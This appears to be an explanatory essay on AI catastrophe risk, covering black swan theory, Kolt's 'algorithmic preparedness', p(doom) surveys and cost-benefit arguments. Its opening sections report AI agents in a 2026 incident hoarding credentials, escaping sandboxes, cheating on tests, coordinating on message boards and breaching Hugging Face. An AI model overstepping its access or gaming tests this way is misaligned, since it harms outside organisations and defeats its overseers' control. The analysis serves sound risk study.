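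Agents in the incident collected credentials and access far beyond what any single task required, on the chance that these would prove useful, which fits instrumental convergence. Some also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. Even this is consistent with the theory, because the volunteers had often concluded that they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, and so staying in operation was worth little to them. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents reported that their credentials had stopped working, and others waited for the service to come back.

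### Incidents at other organisations

Anthropic has had problems similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. If the evaluations were misconfigured, some of the fault lies with the people who set them up. Anthropic has also reported that agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

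The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it when noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving the institute and a company called Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies before it investigated that attack.

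This recurrence makes it hard to blame all the breaches on one company's insecure sandbox. It is weaker evidence of how agents behave in everyday use, because the breaches at both OpenAI and Anthropic happened in cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI at least had told its agents to attack something. But OpenAI had earlier problems with agents doing other work. On 8 May, an agent was completing a spreadsheet, and its instructions pointed to online files that it had no permission to access. It tried to break through the software service to get them. The agent that wrote the 12 May note was looking for a missing protein database.

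### A warning shot or a failed test?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, goes further in *'Warning shots' for AI*, writing that "we are losing control of AI agents". It considers the incident the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony if a human did it.

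Others see the incident as an accident with a dangerous tool. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called it an "accidental cyberattack" and relayed the observation that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running models and code from strangers. OpenAI's technical report also supports this view. It describes the agents' actions as a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test.

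There are good reasons to treat the attack as a testing failure. OpenAI told agents to hack, gave many of them tasks with no solution, let some run for days, left safeguards off and did not act on alarms. It has since found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also says that its chain-of-thought monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI reached both conclusions in hindsight and has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and the claim about monitoring concerns the system it had in late August. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough. As a rough estimate, it would reduce the 700 attackers to seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials and post them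 for the rest.

The weakest part of the testing-failure account is the claim that the agents were pursuing a goal people had set. People had told them to get the flag only through one specified weakness. The agents instead pursued a passing score, and some then took on the goals of other agents. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems and to communicate without permission became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the probing. So part of the fault was in the model, and a better sandbox would have contained that fault but not removed it.

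The incident also falls short as evidence of a loss of control in other ways. Wijk and colleagues describe no aim beyond passing the tests, helping other agents pass and gathering access that might help with either, and nothing suggests a lasting bid for power. People also regained control fairly easily once they noticed. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked the research model away. Noticing took longer, with almost ten weeks between the first note and the alert of 19 July. A system that was trying to hide from people might have gone unnoticed for longer.

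Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new and asks why it attracted so much notice. Agents had escaped sandboxes and cheated on tests before. But in this incident hundreds of separate agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any one of them, which is harder to dismiss as familiar, and Wijk and colleagues call its scale and complexity unprecedented.

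Some evidence that would help decide between these accounts may already exist. The outside investigation stopped at 13 July, so it did not cover the six days in which agents broke further into OpenAI's network. If they did so only to look for clues about the scorer, that would support the testing-failure account. Evidence for the warning-shot account would include signs that agents tried to keep their access after their tests had ended, copy themselves elsewhere or hide from staff. It would also include a finding that agents would do much worse things under pressure, a question outside the scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI.

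Researchers could learn more by repeating the test with solvable tasks, or by letting agents report a task as broken and stop without penalty. If the misconduct disappeared, bad test design would explain most of it. OpenAI says that it now rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. The main test of that training is whether later, more capable models also stop in situations unlike the ones they trained on. The repairs of early July are not encouraging, because agents found another way onto the internet within days, but those repairs changed only the software service and not the model. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motives lay behind them and how training produced those motives.

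## Would an AI catastrophe be a black swan?

The attack on Hugging Face surprised OpenAI, despite several warnings. Some scholars expect the worst AI disasters to be similarly surprising but far more damaging, and call them "black swans". Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about uncertainty, coined the term and gave it a stricter meaning than most people who now use it.

### Taleb's three criteria

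Europeans assumed all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia. In *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007), a black swan is an event with three attributes. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility", it has an extreme impact, and people come up with explanations afterwards that make it seem predictable. A black swan need not be a disaster. Taleb's examples include the spread of the internet and the end of the Soviet bloc, as well as the events of 1914 and the stock-market crash of 1987.

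His best-known illustration, adapted from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, is about a turkey. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) describes a turkey that is fed every day for 1,000 days, and each meal is further evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 it is unexpectedly slaughtered. The turkey's data were accurate, but it was most confident when it was in the most danger. The butcher was not surprised, because he had planned the slaughter.

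Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. A footnote to the *Prologue* on Taleb's website, Fooled by Randomness, calls the search for an "objective Black Swan", one that would look the same to all observers, the most severe mistake in interpreting his idea. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. An AI catastrophe could similarly be a black swan for a finance minister but not for an AI researcher, so the question in the heading can only be answered for a particular observer.

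### Fat tails

The theory behind the metaphor is statistical. Body weight roughly follows a bell curve, in which extreme values are rare and do not matter much. If the heaviest person in the world joins a group of 1,000 people, the group's total weight barely changes. If Bill Gates joins, its total wealth may increase by a factor of more than 100,000, according to Taleb. Wealth has a *fat tail*, which means that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve.

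A common model of a fat tail is a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). The exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1.5, a loss twice as large is about 2.8 times rarer (2^1.5), and a loss ten times as large is about 32 times rarer. On a bell curve, the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 740, and the chance of landing more than six above it is about 1 in a billion. Doubling the distance from the average therefore makes the event more than a million times rarer.

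Under a power law there is also no typical disaster. With an exponent of 1.5, losses above any given threshold average three times that threshold, however high it is. On a bell curve, by contrast, events more than six standard deviations above the mean average only about 6.2 standard deviations above it. Taleb expects a war that kills more than 5 million people to kill around 10 million, or more. Someone can therefore correctly predict that a war will happen and still be very wrong about how bad it will be.

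Knowing the exponent would help, but people have to estimate it from past events, which include few of the largest ones. Taleb made more than 40,000 such estimates from economic data and found an average error of more than 1. An error of 1 makes a large difference. If the exponent is 1.5, a loss 100 times some threshold is 1,000 times rarer than a loss at the threshold, but if it is 2.5, the same loss is 100,000 times rarer.

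The evidence for fat tails in finance is strong. Taleb attached a 2009 paper on 43 economic variables to *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The paper shows how much the single most extreme day contributed to a standard measure of extreme price movements. For the S&P 500 index of US shares, a single day accounted for 79% of this measure over 56 years. If price movements followed a bell curve, the most extreme day in a sample of 10,000 would be expected to account for about 0.6%.

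No comparable series of AI disasters exists, so anyone who says AI risk has a fat tail is arguing by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for some harms. For example, a flaw in a widely used model might affect one customer or all of them, and nothing about the flaw keeps the damage near an average.

### Takeover, infrastructure failure and market crash

An AI takeover would have an extreme impact, but it fits the other criteria for a black swan poorly. People have warned about it for decades. The economist John Kay takes black swans to be events that people cannot conceive of, and so cannot assign a probability to. In *Coronavirus*, Kay (2020) lists out-of-control AI and robots with pandemics and runaway climate change as threats "we can at least perceive". He thinks the end of the world is more likely to come from something nobody has imagined. If a takeover caused human extinction, nobody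 would be left to explain it afterwards. If some people survived, most of their explanation would date from before the event.

A failure of AI in infrastructure fits the criteria better. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023), the legal scholar Noam Kolt imagines engineers telling an AI system to reduce the energy use of water treatment plants, and the system cutting off their power. In a worse version, it learns to shut plants down only when the operators will not notice. An operator who has watched such a system run smoothly for 1,000 days is much like the turkey. One plant's failure would still be a local emergency, so whether the failure meets the second criterion depends on how many plants use the same software. Kolt cites a 2017 security breach in which a single weakness in a common software framework exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers.

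The attack on Hugging Face surprised almost everyone, but it did too little damage to meet the second criterion for a black swan.

A market crash caused by AI is the weakest candidate for a black swan, because markets have crashed many times and automated trading has already contributed to financial turmoil. A new kind of crash is conceivable. In *Could a ‘grey swan’ event bring down the AI revolution*, Shackell suggests that an AI able to manipulate markets on its own would make existing financial security systems obsolete, and that news of such an AI might be enough to cause a crash. Because he has published the idea, such a crash would be slightly less of an outlier.

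Taleb himself has warned about AI and markets. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek showed that it could build capable AI at lower cost, and investors sold shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Taleb called the fall "very little" considering the risks in the industry, according to Fortune (2025), and warned that future selloffs could be two to three times worse (Ma, 2025). In February 2026 he told Bloomberg that investors were overestimating how long the leading AI companies would stay on top, and that software companies could go bankrupt, as Asia Business Daily reports in *AI Boom Nearing Its End*. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, keeps a public record of AI incidents that classes his warning as a "hazard", meaning that harm could plausibly follow but has not yet happened (*Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies*, 2026).

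Taleb is scientific adviser to Universa, a hedge fund that offers investors protection against market crashes, so he has a financial interest in investors worrying about crashes. His remarks are about share prices, so it would be wrong to quote them in support of either side of the argument about AI takeover. A crash he has publicly predicted could not be a black swan for him, though its size might still surprise him.

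### Can people be surprised by something they predicted?

*The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan* reports that Taleb was "irritated" in March 2020 to hear people apply his term to COVID-19. He complained that it had become "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". He, Bill Gates and others had warned of a pandemic, and he considered it a white swan. By that standard, an AI takeover, which people have also warned of, would not be a black swan either. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) recalls that more than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

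The reply is that people can expect a disaster in outline and still have no idea what it will be like. Victoria University of Wellington's *Why didn't we see COVID-19 coming* (2020) called the pandemic a "typical black swan event" because its impact surprised most people. Hardly anybody could have said five months earlier that airlines would ground 96% of their aircraft, or that the price of oil could fall below zero. Taleb's own writing partly supports this reply. He notes that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude, yet the war is one of the main examples in his book. It is not obvious why the pandemic shouldn't also count as a black swan.

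AI might also be unusually good at surprising people who expect trouble. Taleb points out that in a contest with a thinking enemy, knowledge can become useless once the enemy knows you have it. Unlike a virus, an AI agent can read a preparedness plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper describing their test and spent days working on ways around a check they expected to find. Defenders would block the routes to a takeover they had thought of, so a successful takeover would probably use a different route.

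Taleb goes further and claims that the September 11 attacks would not have happened if people had thought them reasonably conceivable the day before, because aeroplanes would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. This assumes that people act on what they know, which OpenAI's staff failed to do after the alarm in June.

All of this shows that the course of an AI disaster could surprise even people who were expecting one, but not that those in charge would have had no reason to prepare. The turkey had no way to find out about the butcher, but ministers can read open letters warning about AI. If a disaster counted as a black swan whenever officials found the warnings unconvincing, they could turn any foreseeable disaster into one by ignoring the warnings. In *Foreseeable Unforeseeables*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2020) similarly criticized the response to the pandemic, writing that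 political leaders seem to take seriously only disasters that killed many of their own citizens within living memory. No government can now plausibly claim that the idea of losing control of AI took it by surprise, although it might be surprised by when or how this happened, or by how much harm it did.

### Kolt's "algorithmic black swans"

Kolt based a programme of regulation on the black swan metaphor. He posted his article in March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and the Washington University Law Review published it in 2024. He starts from Taleb's definition but applies it to almost any large-scale harm to society. His examples outside AI are the 2008 recession, COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. His AI examples range from an attack on the scale of 11 September, carried out through aviation control systems, to the slow manipulation of public opinion.

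Kolt argues that the market will not deal with such harms. AI companies are racing each other, and one that spends more on safety may fall behind. About 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety. Companies also avoid most of the cost of the harm they cause. If an AI coding tool produces insecure programs, the main victims are the people who use those programs. They may never have heard of the tool and have little recourse against its maker. Kolt compares this to carbon emissions, where the polluter pays little of the cost.

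He found three gaps in the laws and guidelines under discussion in the United States and the European Union.

The first concerned general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Many companies build products on top of one model, so a defect in it can appear in all of them. No major US proposal mentioned such systems. The draft of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, did cover them, but it exempted developers from the duties for high-risk systems if they told customers in the instructions to avoid high-risk uses.

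AI could also be misused. Researchers had used drug-discovery AI models to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours, and stealing a model may be little harder than copying a file. Kolt thought dangerous AI needed controls like those on nuclear material or pathogens, but the American guidelines barely mentioned misuse, and the draft AI Act exempted systems developed for scientific research.

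The third gap was systemic risk, the gradual erosion of political institutions and shared values. Kolt's example was the algorithm that chooses what people see on social media. It brings in more money when users click more, and users with extreme views tend to click more predictably, so it can increase revenue by making people more extreme. Kolt objected that the draft AI Act was essentially a product-safety law, which protects individual consumers and is poorly suited to addressing damage to a democracy.

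He was judging drafts, so his criticisms do not automatically apply to the Act that the EU adopted. He also pointed out that companies had agreed on practices for releasing models but not, as far as anybody knew, on safety rules for research and development, and that no database recorded accidents at that stage. The Hugging Face attack, which came out of an internal test, has since strengthened that complaint.

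To fill the gaps, Kolt proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness":

1. **Anticipation.** Regulators should make the prevention of large-scale harm an explicit aim and find out what new models can do. They could test the models themselves, require developers to report their own audits, or protect and pay whistleblowers.
2. **Diversification.** They should use many measures that are unlikely to fail together, such as making chip manufacturers vet their customers, taxing or subsidising developers to improve safety, and limiting what users can do with a finished model. Kolt also wants several regulators in competition with one another.
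3. **Scalability.** Human supervision will become too slow and expensive as AI makes more decisions, so regulators should invest in automated ways of checking it.
4. **Experimentation.** They should try out new rules and measure the results. A regulator might pay people to find flaws in high-risk systems, assign different rewards at random to see which works best, and plant a few flaws to see whether anyone reports them.
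5. **Recalibrating risk.** Cost-benefit analysis should give more weight to the worst outcomes, especially where nobody can put a probability on them.

Few of Kolt's examples would pass Taleb's test. Taleb denies that the pandemic was a black swan, and according to the 2009 paper attached to his testimony, the financial crisis was not one either for an observer who had looked closely at the banks' methods. The invasion of Ukraine did not surprise the Russian government, which ordered it. Kolt writes that people have known for over a decade that AI systems can manipulate preferences, so it is hard to call further manipulation an outlier. His claim that many future harms are "unknown unknowns" is more defensible, but he cannot give examples of harms that nobody has yet thought of.

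His case for regulation rests on who pays for the damage and on what the drafts left out, so it doesn't depend on the black swan label. If anything, a foreseeable harm that nobody has an incentive to prevent is a better reason for a law than an unforeseeable one.

Kolt and Taleb disagree more seriously about forecasting. When the House committee was considering a government office to measure financial risk, Taleb told it that this was an attempt to create a "Soviet-style central risk manager". He thought the office would make matters worse, because people take more risks once they have a number, even one they know is unreliable. He cited an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before passing sentence and gave sentences 50% longer after a high roll. The same objection would apply to a regulator who published the annual probability of an AI disaster, but mostly not to Kolt's first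 principle, because testing whether a model can break into a computer measures an existing capability. The two men are closer on the other principles. Competing regulators and uncorrelated safeguards resemble the redundancy Taleb recommends, and he too wants the people who take risks to bear the losses.

### Grey swans and machine learning

A *grey swan* is a rare, high-impact event that people can foresee but do not prepare for. Shackell puts the pandemic in this category, since there had been pandemics before and this one still caught the world off guard. His AI examples are mainly shocks that could halt the AI boom: terrorists using cheap models to help design toxins, a court ruling that exposes developers to huge damages for their training data, or a free model good enough to wipe out the industry's profits. He considers a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips come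 from, nearly a white swan. Shackell says Taleb seems to have little enthusiasm for the term "grey swan", although Part Three of *The Black Swan* is titled "Those Gray Swans of Extremistan", Extremistan being Taleb's name for the parts of life with fat tails.

"Grey swan" describes an AI takeover better than "black swan" does, at least for people who know the argument that one could happen. But using the term presupposes that a takeover is possible. Someone who thinks the argument fails will reject both labels, and the metaphor gives them no reason to reconsider.

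Machine-learning researchers often use "black swan" more loosely, for any statistically rare event that carries a very high risk, even if people foresaw it. For example, a machine-learning controller at a water plant might encounter a combination of flood and power failure that was absent from its training data but that its engineers knew could happen. In this sense a black swan is an engineering problem, and engineers can simulate such events and test how a system performs.

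Researchers in that field usually assume that black swans come from a changing world. Some researchers argue that they can also occur in an unchanging one, because people misjudge how likely an event is or how bad it would be. This view is closer to that of Taleb, who blames black swans on misplaced confidence. But these researchers hope to build algorithms that correct the misjudgement, while Taleb doubts that anyone can estimate such risks well enough to know the correct judgement.

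### Preparing without prediction

The metaphor's most useful contribution to AI policy is Taleb's advice to worry less about forecasting a disaster and more about surviving it. He recommends redundancy over efficiency. Electricity grids, for example, have become so efficient that they cannot cope with unexpected surges. A water company could keep enough trained staff to run its plants by hand, and hospitals in the same city could avoid depending on the same AI model. Such measures would help whether the cause of a failure was a bug, a saboteur or a rogue AI agent, so people who disagree completely about the chance of an AI takeover could support them.

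He also asks for evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of danger. A person can refuse a glass of water without proof that it is poisoned. On this view, several years without an AI catastrophe are not very reassuring, since the turkey also went almost three years without harm. It is harder to say how far governments should carry this reasoning, because refusing a useful technology also means giving up its benefits.

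Redundancy helps much less against a takeover. It works when one part of a system fails and another keeps going, but a capable AI might attack the backup as well, and civilisation itself has no backup. The remaining option is to reduce exposure, by limiting what AI systems can reach or by not building the most dangerous ones. That is far more expensive than keeping a few engineers on call, and justifying it means arguing about how likely a takeover is, which redundancy had made unnecessary.

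Any preparation also has a political problem, which Taleb illustrates with a thought experiment. A legislator passes a law requiring airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, and it takes effect on 10 September 2001. The law prevents the attacks, but nobody ever learns this. The airlines resent the cost, pilots complain, and the public may well vote the legislator out. A government that prevented an AI disaster would likewise have no visible benefit to set against the cost.

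Calling a disaster a black swan can also excuse the failures of those responsible. Early in the pandemic, the head of a Canadian disaster-research institute warned in The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event* that people who treat an outbreak as astronomically rare will fail to prepare for the next one. He added that the officials responsible would use its supposed rarity to dismiss their own failures. The Week's *Is coronavirus really a black swan event* also objected that governments could use the term to escape accountability. These are opinions, and neither writer measured whether the label made anyone prepare less. An AI company could use the same excuse. If OpenAI had called the attack on Hugging Face a black swan, it would have been claiming that nothing pointed to such an event, even though its own monitoring tool had raised an alarm two weeks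 earlier.

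## How can governments weigh a disaster whose probability is disputed?

A water company can keep spare engineers on call without knowing how likely an AI takeover is. But a government that wants to stop companies from training stronger models has to explain why the danger justifies the restriction, and that usually means quoting a probability. People in the field informally call their own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their *p(doom)*. Published estimates range from almost zero to 100%, and many of them are answers to different questions.

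### Where the numbers come from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest survey. In late 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

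AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. A Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same figures, rounded. The mean rose by only about two points, and the doubled median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds.

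AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to the later survey, and about 10% replied. Nobody knows whether the other 90% worry less. Researchers with strong views may be more eager to answer, but AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on. Everyone answered before the incidents of 2026.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Aaron Scher of MIRI told the broadcaster TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". But the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, so a researcher could answer 10% and expect nobody to die. When Grace and colleagues worded the question in several ways in 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%. Answers about timing varied even more with the wording.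 In the later survey, the researchers collectively expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but every *occupation* only by 2098.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a more demanding method, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to change one another's minds. The table compares their estimates with the quartiles of the December 2024 survey, which Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads off a published chart. In each group surveyed, a quarter of respondents gave a figure at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter gave one at or above the upper quartile.

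| Who answered, and about what | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers paid people for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. The superforecasters are better at forecasting in general and the experts know more about AI, but neither group has a track record of predicting extinctions.

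In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked a new panel a different question. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives estimates of the chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts this at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Part of the disagreement over p(doom) is therefore about how capable AI will become.

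When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, superforecasters gave a higher median probability than experts, 70% against 62%. The harder disagreement is about whether such an event would grow into something far worse or would frighten governments into acting before it did.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher short-term figures. The 272 experts it surveyed in late 2025 gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. "Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the risks include unemployment and environmental harm. Losses of that size are common in a world economy of over $100 trillion, so these estimates are weak evidence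 about the chance of extinction.

Some people who have worked at the leading laboratories give higher figures than the surveys do. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction or a "catastrophic derailment" of civilisation at roughly one in three, though he called this an intuitive judgement, not the output of a model, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, as Smartmania notes. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next ten years, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which could mean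 by 2030.

Self-selection can greatly change such estimates. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

Forecasts of AI's capabilities, at least, have begun to build up a record, and so far some look too cautious. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the famously hard Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, though these need not be as hard as the Millennium problems. Experts disagree widely about AI's chances of solving a Millennium problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey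 in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. If danger grows with capability, people who underestimated AI's capabilities may also have underestimated its danger, but a mistaken forecast about mathematics does not show how a capable system would behave.

### A $10 billion policy

Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and cuts the probability of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%. If the original probability is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or *p* × $1 trillion. The policy breaks even if *p* is 1%. If *p* is 0.01%, the expected benefit is $0.1 billion and the government has wasted nearly all of the $10 billion, while if *p* is 10%, the expected benefit is $100 billion.

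The published medians fall on both sides of that threshold. If the chance of this loss were the superforecasters' 0.38%, the policy would return $3.8 billion and the government should reject it. If it were the 3% given by the tournament's AI experts, the policy would return $30 billion. The two groups could therefore give opposite advice even if they agreed about the cost, the damage and the effect of the policy.

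A government that cannot choose between estimates might average them, but the higher estimate largely determines the average. Equal weight on 0.01% and 10% gives about 5%, and at that probability the policy easily passes a cost-benefit test. No research now available can settle which estimate is right. Research that did would be worth almost $5 billion, because it would have a 50% chance of saving the policy's $10 billion cost.

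The "tenth" in the example is also a guess. If the policy removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would break even at a 10% probability of disaster. An estimate of p(doom) doesn't show how much a policy would reduce the risk, as a reader commented on an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. For AI, "if nobody acts" has no clear meaning, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. One of Hanania's readers adds that some optimistic forecasters are presumably counting on governments to restrict AI. Citing their low estimates as a reason not to restrict it would be circular.

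A doctoral researcher whose comments appear in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends first working out the probability at which a policy becomes worthwhile. In the researcher's example, people who put the risk at 3% and people who put it at 30% would make the same decision, because both estimates fall on the same side of that threshold.

### When the loss has no limit

Ten trillion dollars is a low estimate of the loss from human extinction. If a government values eight billion lives at $1 million each, extinction costs $8,000 trillion, and the same policy breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The superforecasters' median estimate is roughly 300 times higher. Nearly everyone who estimates the probability of extinction should then support the policy, provided the estimate is meaningful and the policy works.

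The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its extreme in 2009, in work on climate change. His "dismal theorem" holds that if the distribution of possible damage has a fat enough tail, and a collapse of living standards towards zero counts as infinitely bad, the expected benefit of insuring against the collapse is infinite. In a simplified version, each tenfold fall in living standards is ten times as bad as the one before and a tenth as likely. Every step adds the same amount to the expected loss, and since there is no last step, the total is infinite. If each step were only a hundredth as likely as the one before, the total would be finite and fairly small.

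The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on those assumptions. Weitzman accepted that limiting the possible loss removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the limit is set, which is as hard to settle as the probability. The theorem helps little in choosing an AI policy, because nobody has data showing that AI damage has the required tail, and the same infinity applies to any other threat to humanity, including a pandemic that better AI might have prevented. But the theorem does give a reason to distrust any calculation that leaves out the worst cases because they are unlikely.

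Philosophers use a standard thought experiment, *Pascal's mugging*, to warn against letting huge stakes decide everything. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay its contents a trillionfold tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a sum that makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Critics see the same problem in arguments that count all the people who might ever be born, because with enough of them even a minute chance of extinction outweighs every other concern.

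Most people who warn about AI can reply that they are not claiming a tiny chance of disaster. Hubinger puts it at more than 10%, Turner at a third, and Nate Soares told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that everyone dying is the most likely outcome. People insure their houses against much smaller risks. But the reply works only for those who sincerely defend such a figure, not for an advocate who tells a sceptic that one in a billion would be enough. It also leaves open whether the figure has any basis, and a mugger's unsupported claim of a 10% chance of paying would not be a good reason to hand over the wallet.

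### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ask for the evidence behind p(doom) estimates before acting on them, just as anyone would if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think that all three fail for AI existential risk.

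One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Insurers price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from physics how often a huge one should occur, but nobody has equations for technological progress or politics. The remaining way is to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

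A good track record would normally be a reason to rely on such judgement, but their most original argument is that it cannot be one for very rare events. Imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet such cases are so few, and affect scores so little in the usual scoring systems, that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. Under one common scoring rule, however, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover, so a forecaster in doubt has a reason to overestimate.

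Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that other pressures also raise the estimates. People often go into AI research because they think it will change the world, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment. Officials may then misread these estimates. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

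The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something and does not have to be based on past cases. This criticism is partly misplaced, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events but object to using P(Doom) estimates to justify coercion.

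A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a stronger objection by asking why uncertainty should count against only one side. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. Officials who ignore every estimate still have to make a decision, and letting companies continue developing AI makes sense only if the risk is below some level.

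The essay argues that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom, and for that reason it leaves aside the ways in which forecasters might guess too low. That is a respectable political principle, but others would put the burden on companies that expose everyone else to danger, and facts about AI can't settle which principle is right. The essay shows that a survey median of 10% is not a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small.

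Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. An estimated 10% chance of extinction within a decade is hard to falsify, because humanity would probably survive the decade even if the estimate were right. Researchers can still test claims about some of the steps that would lead to extinction and say which parts of the estimate rest on evidence.

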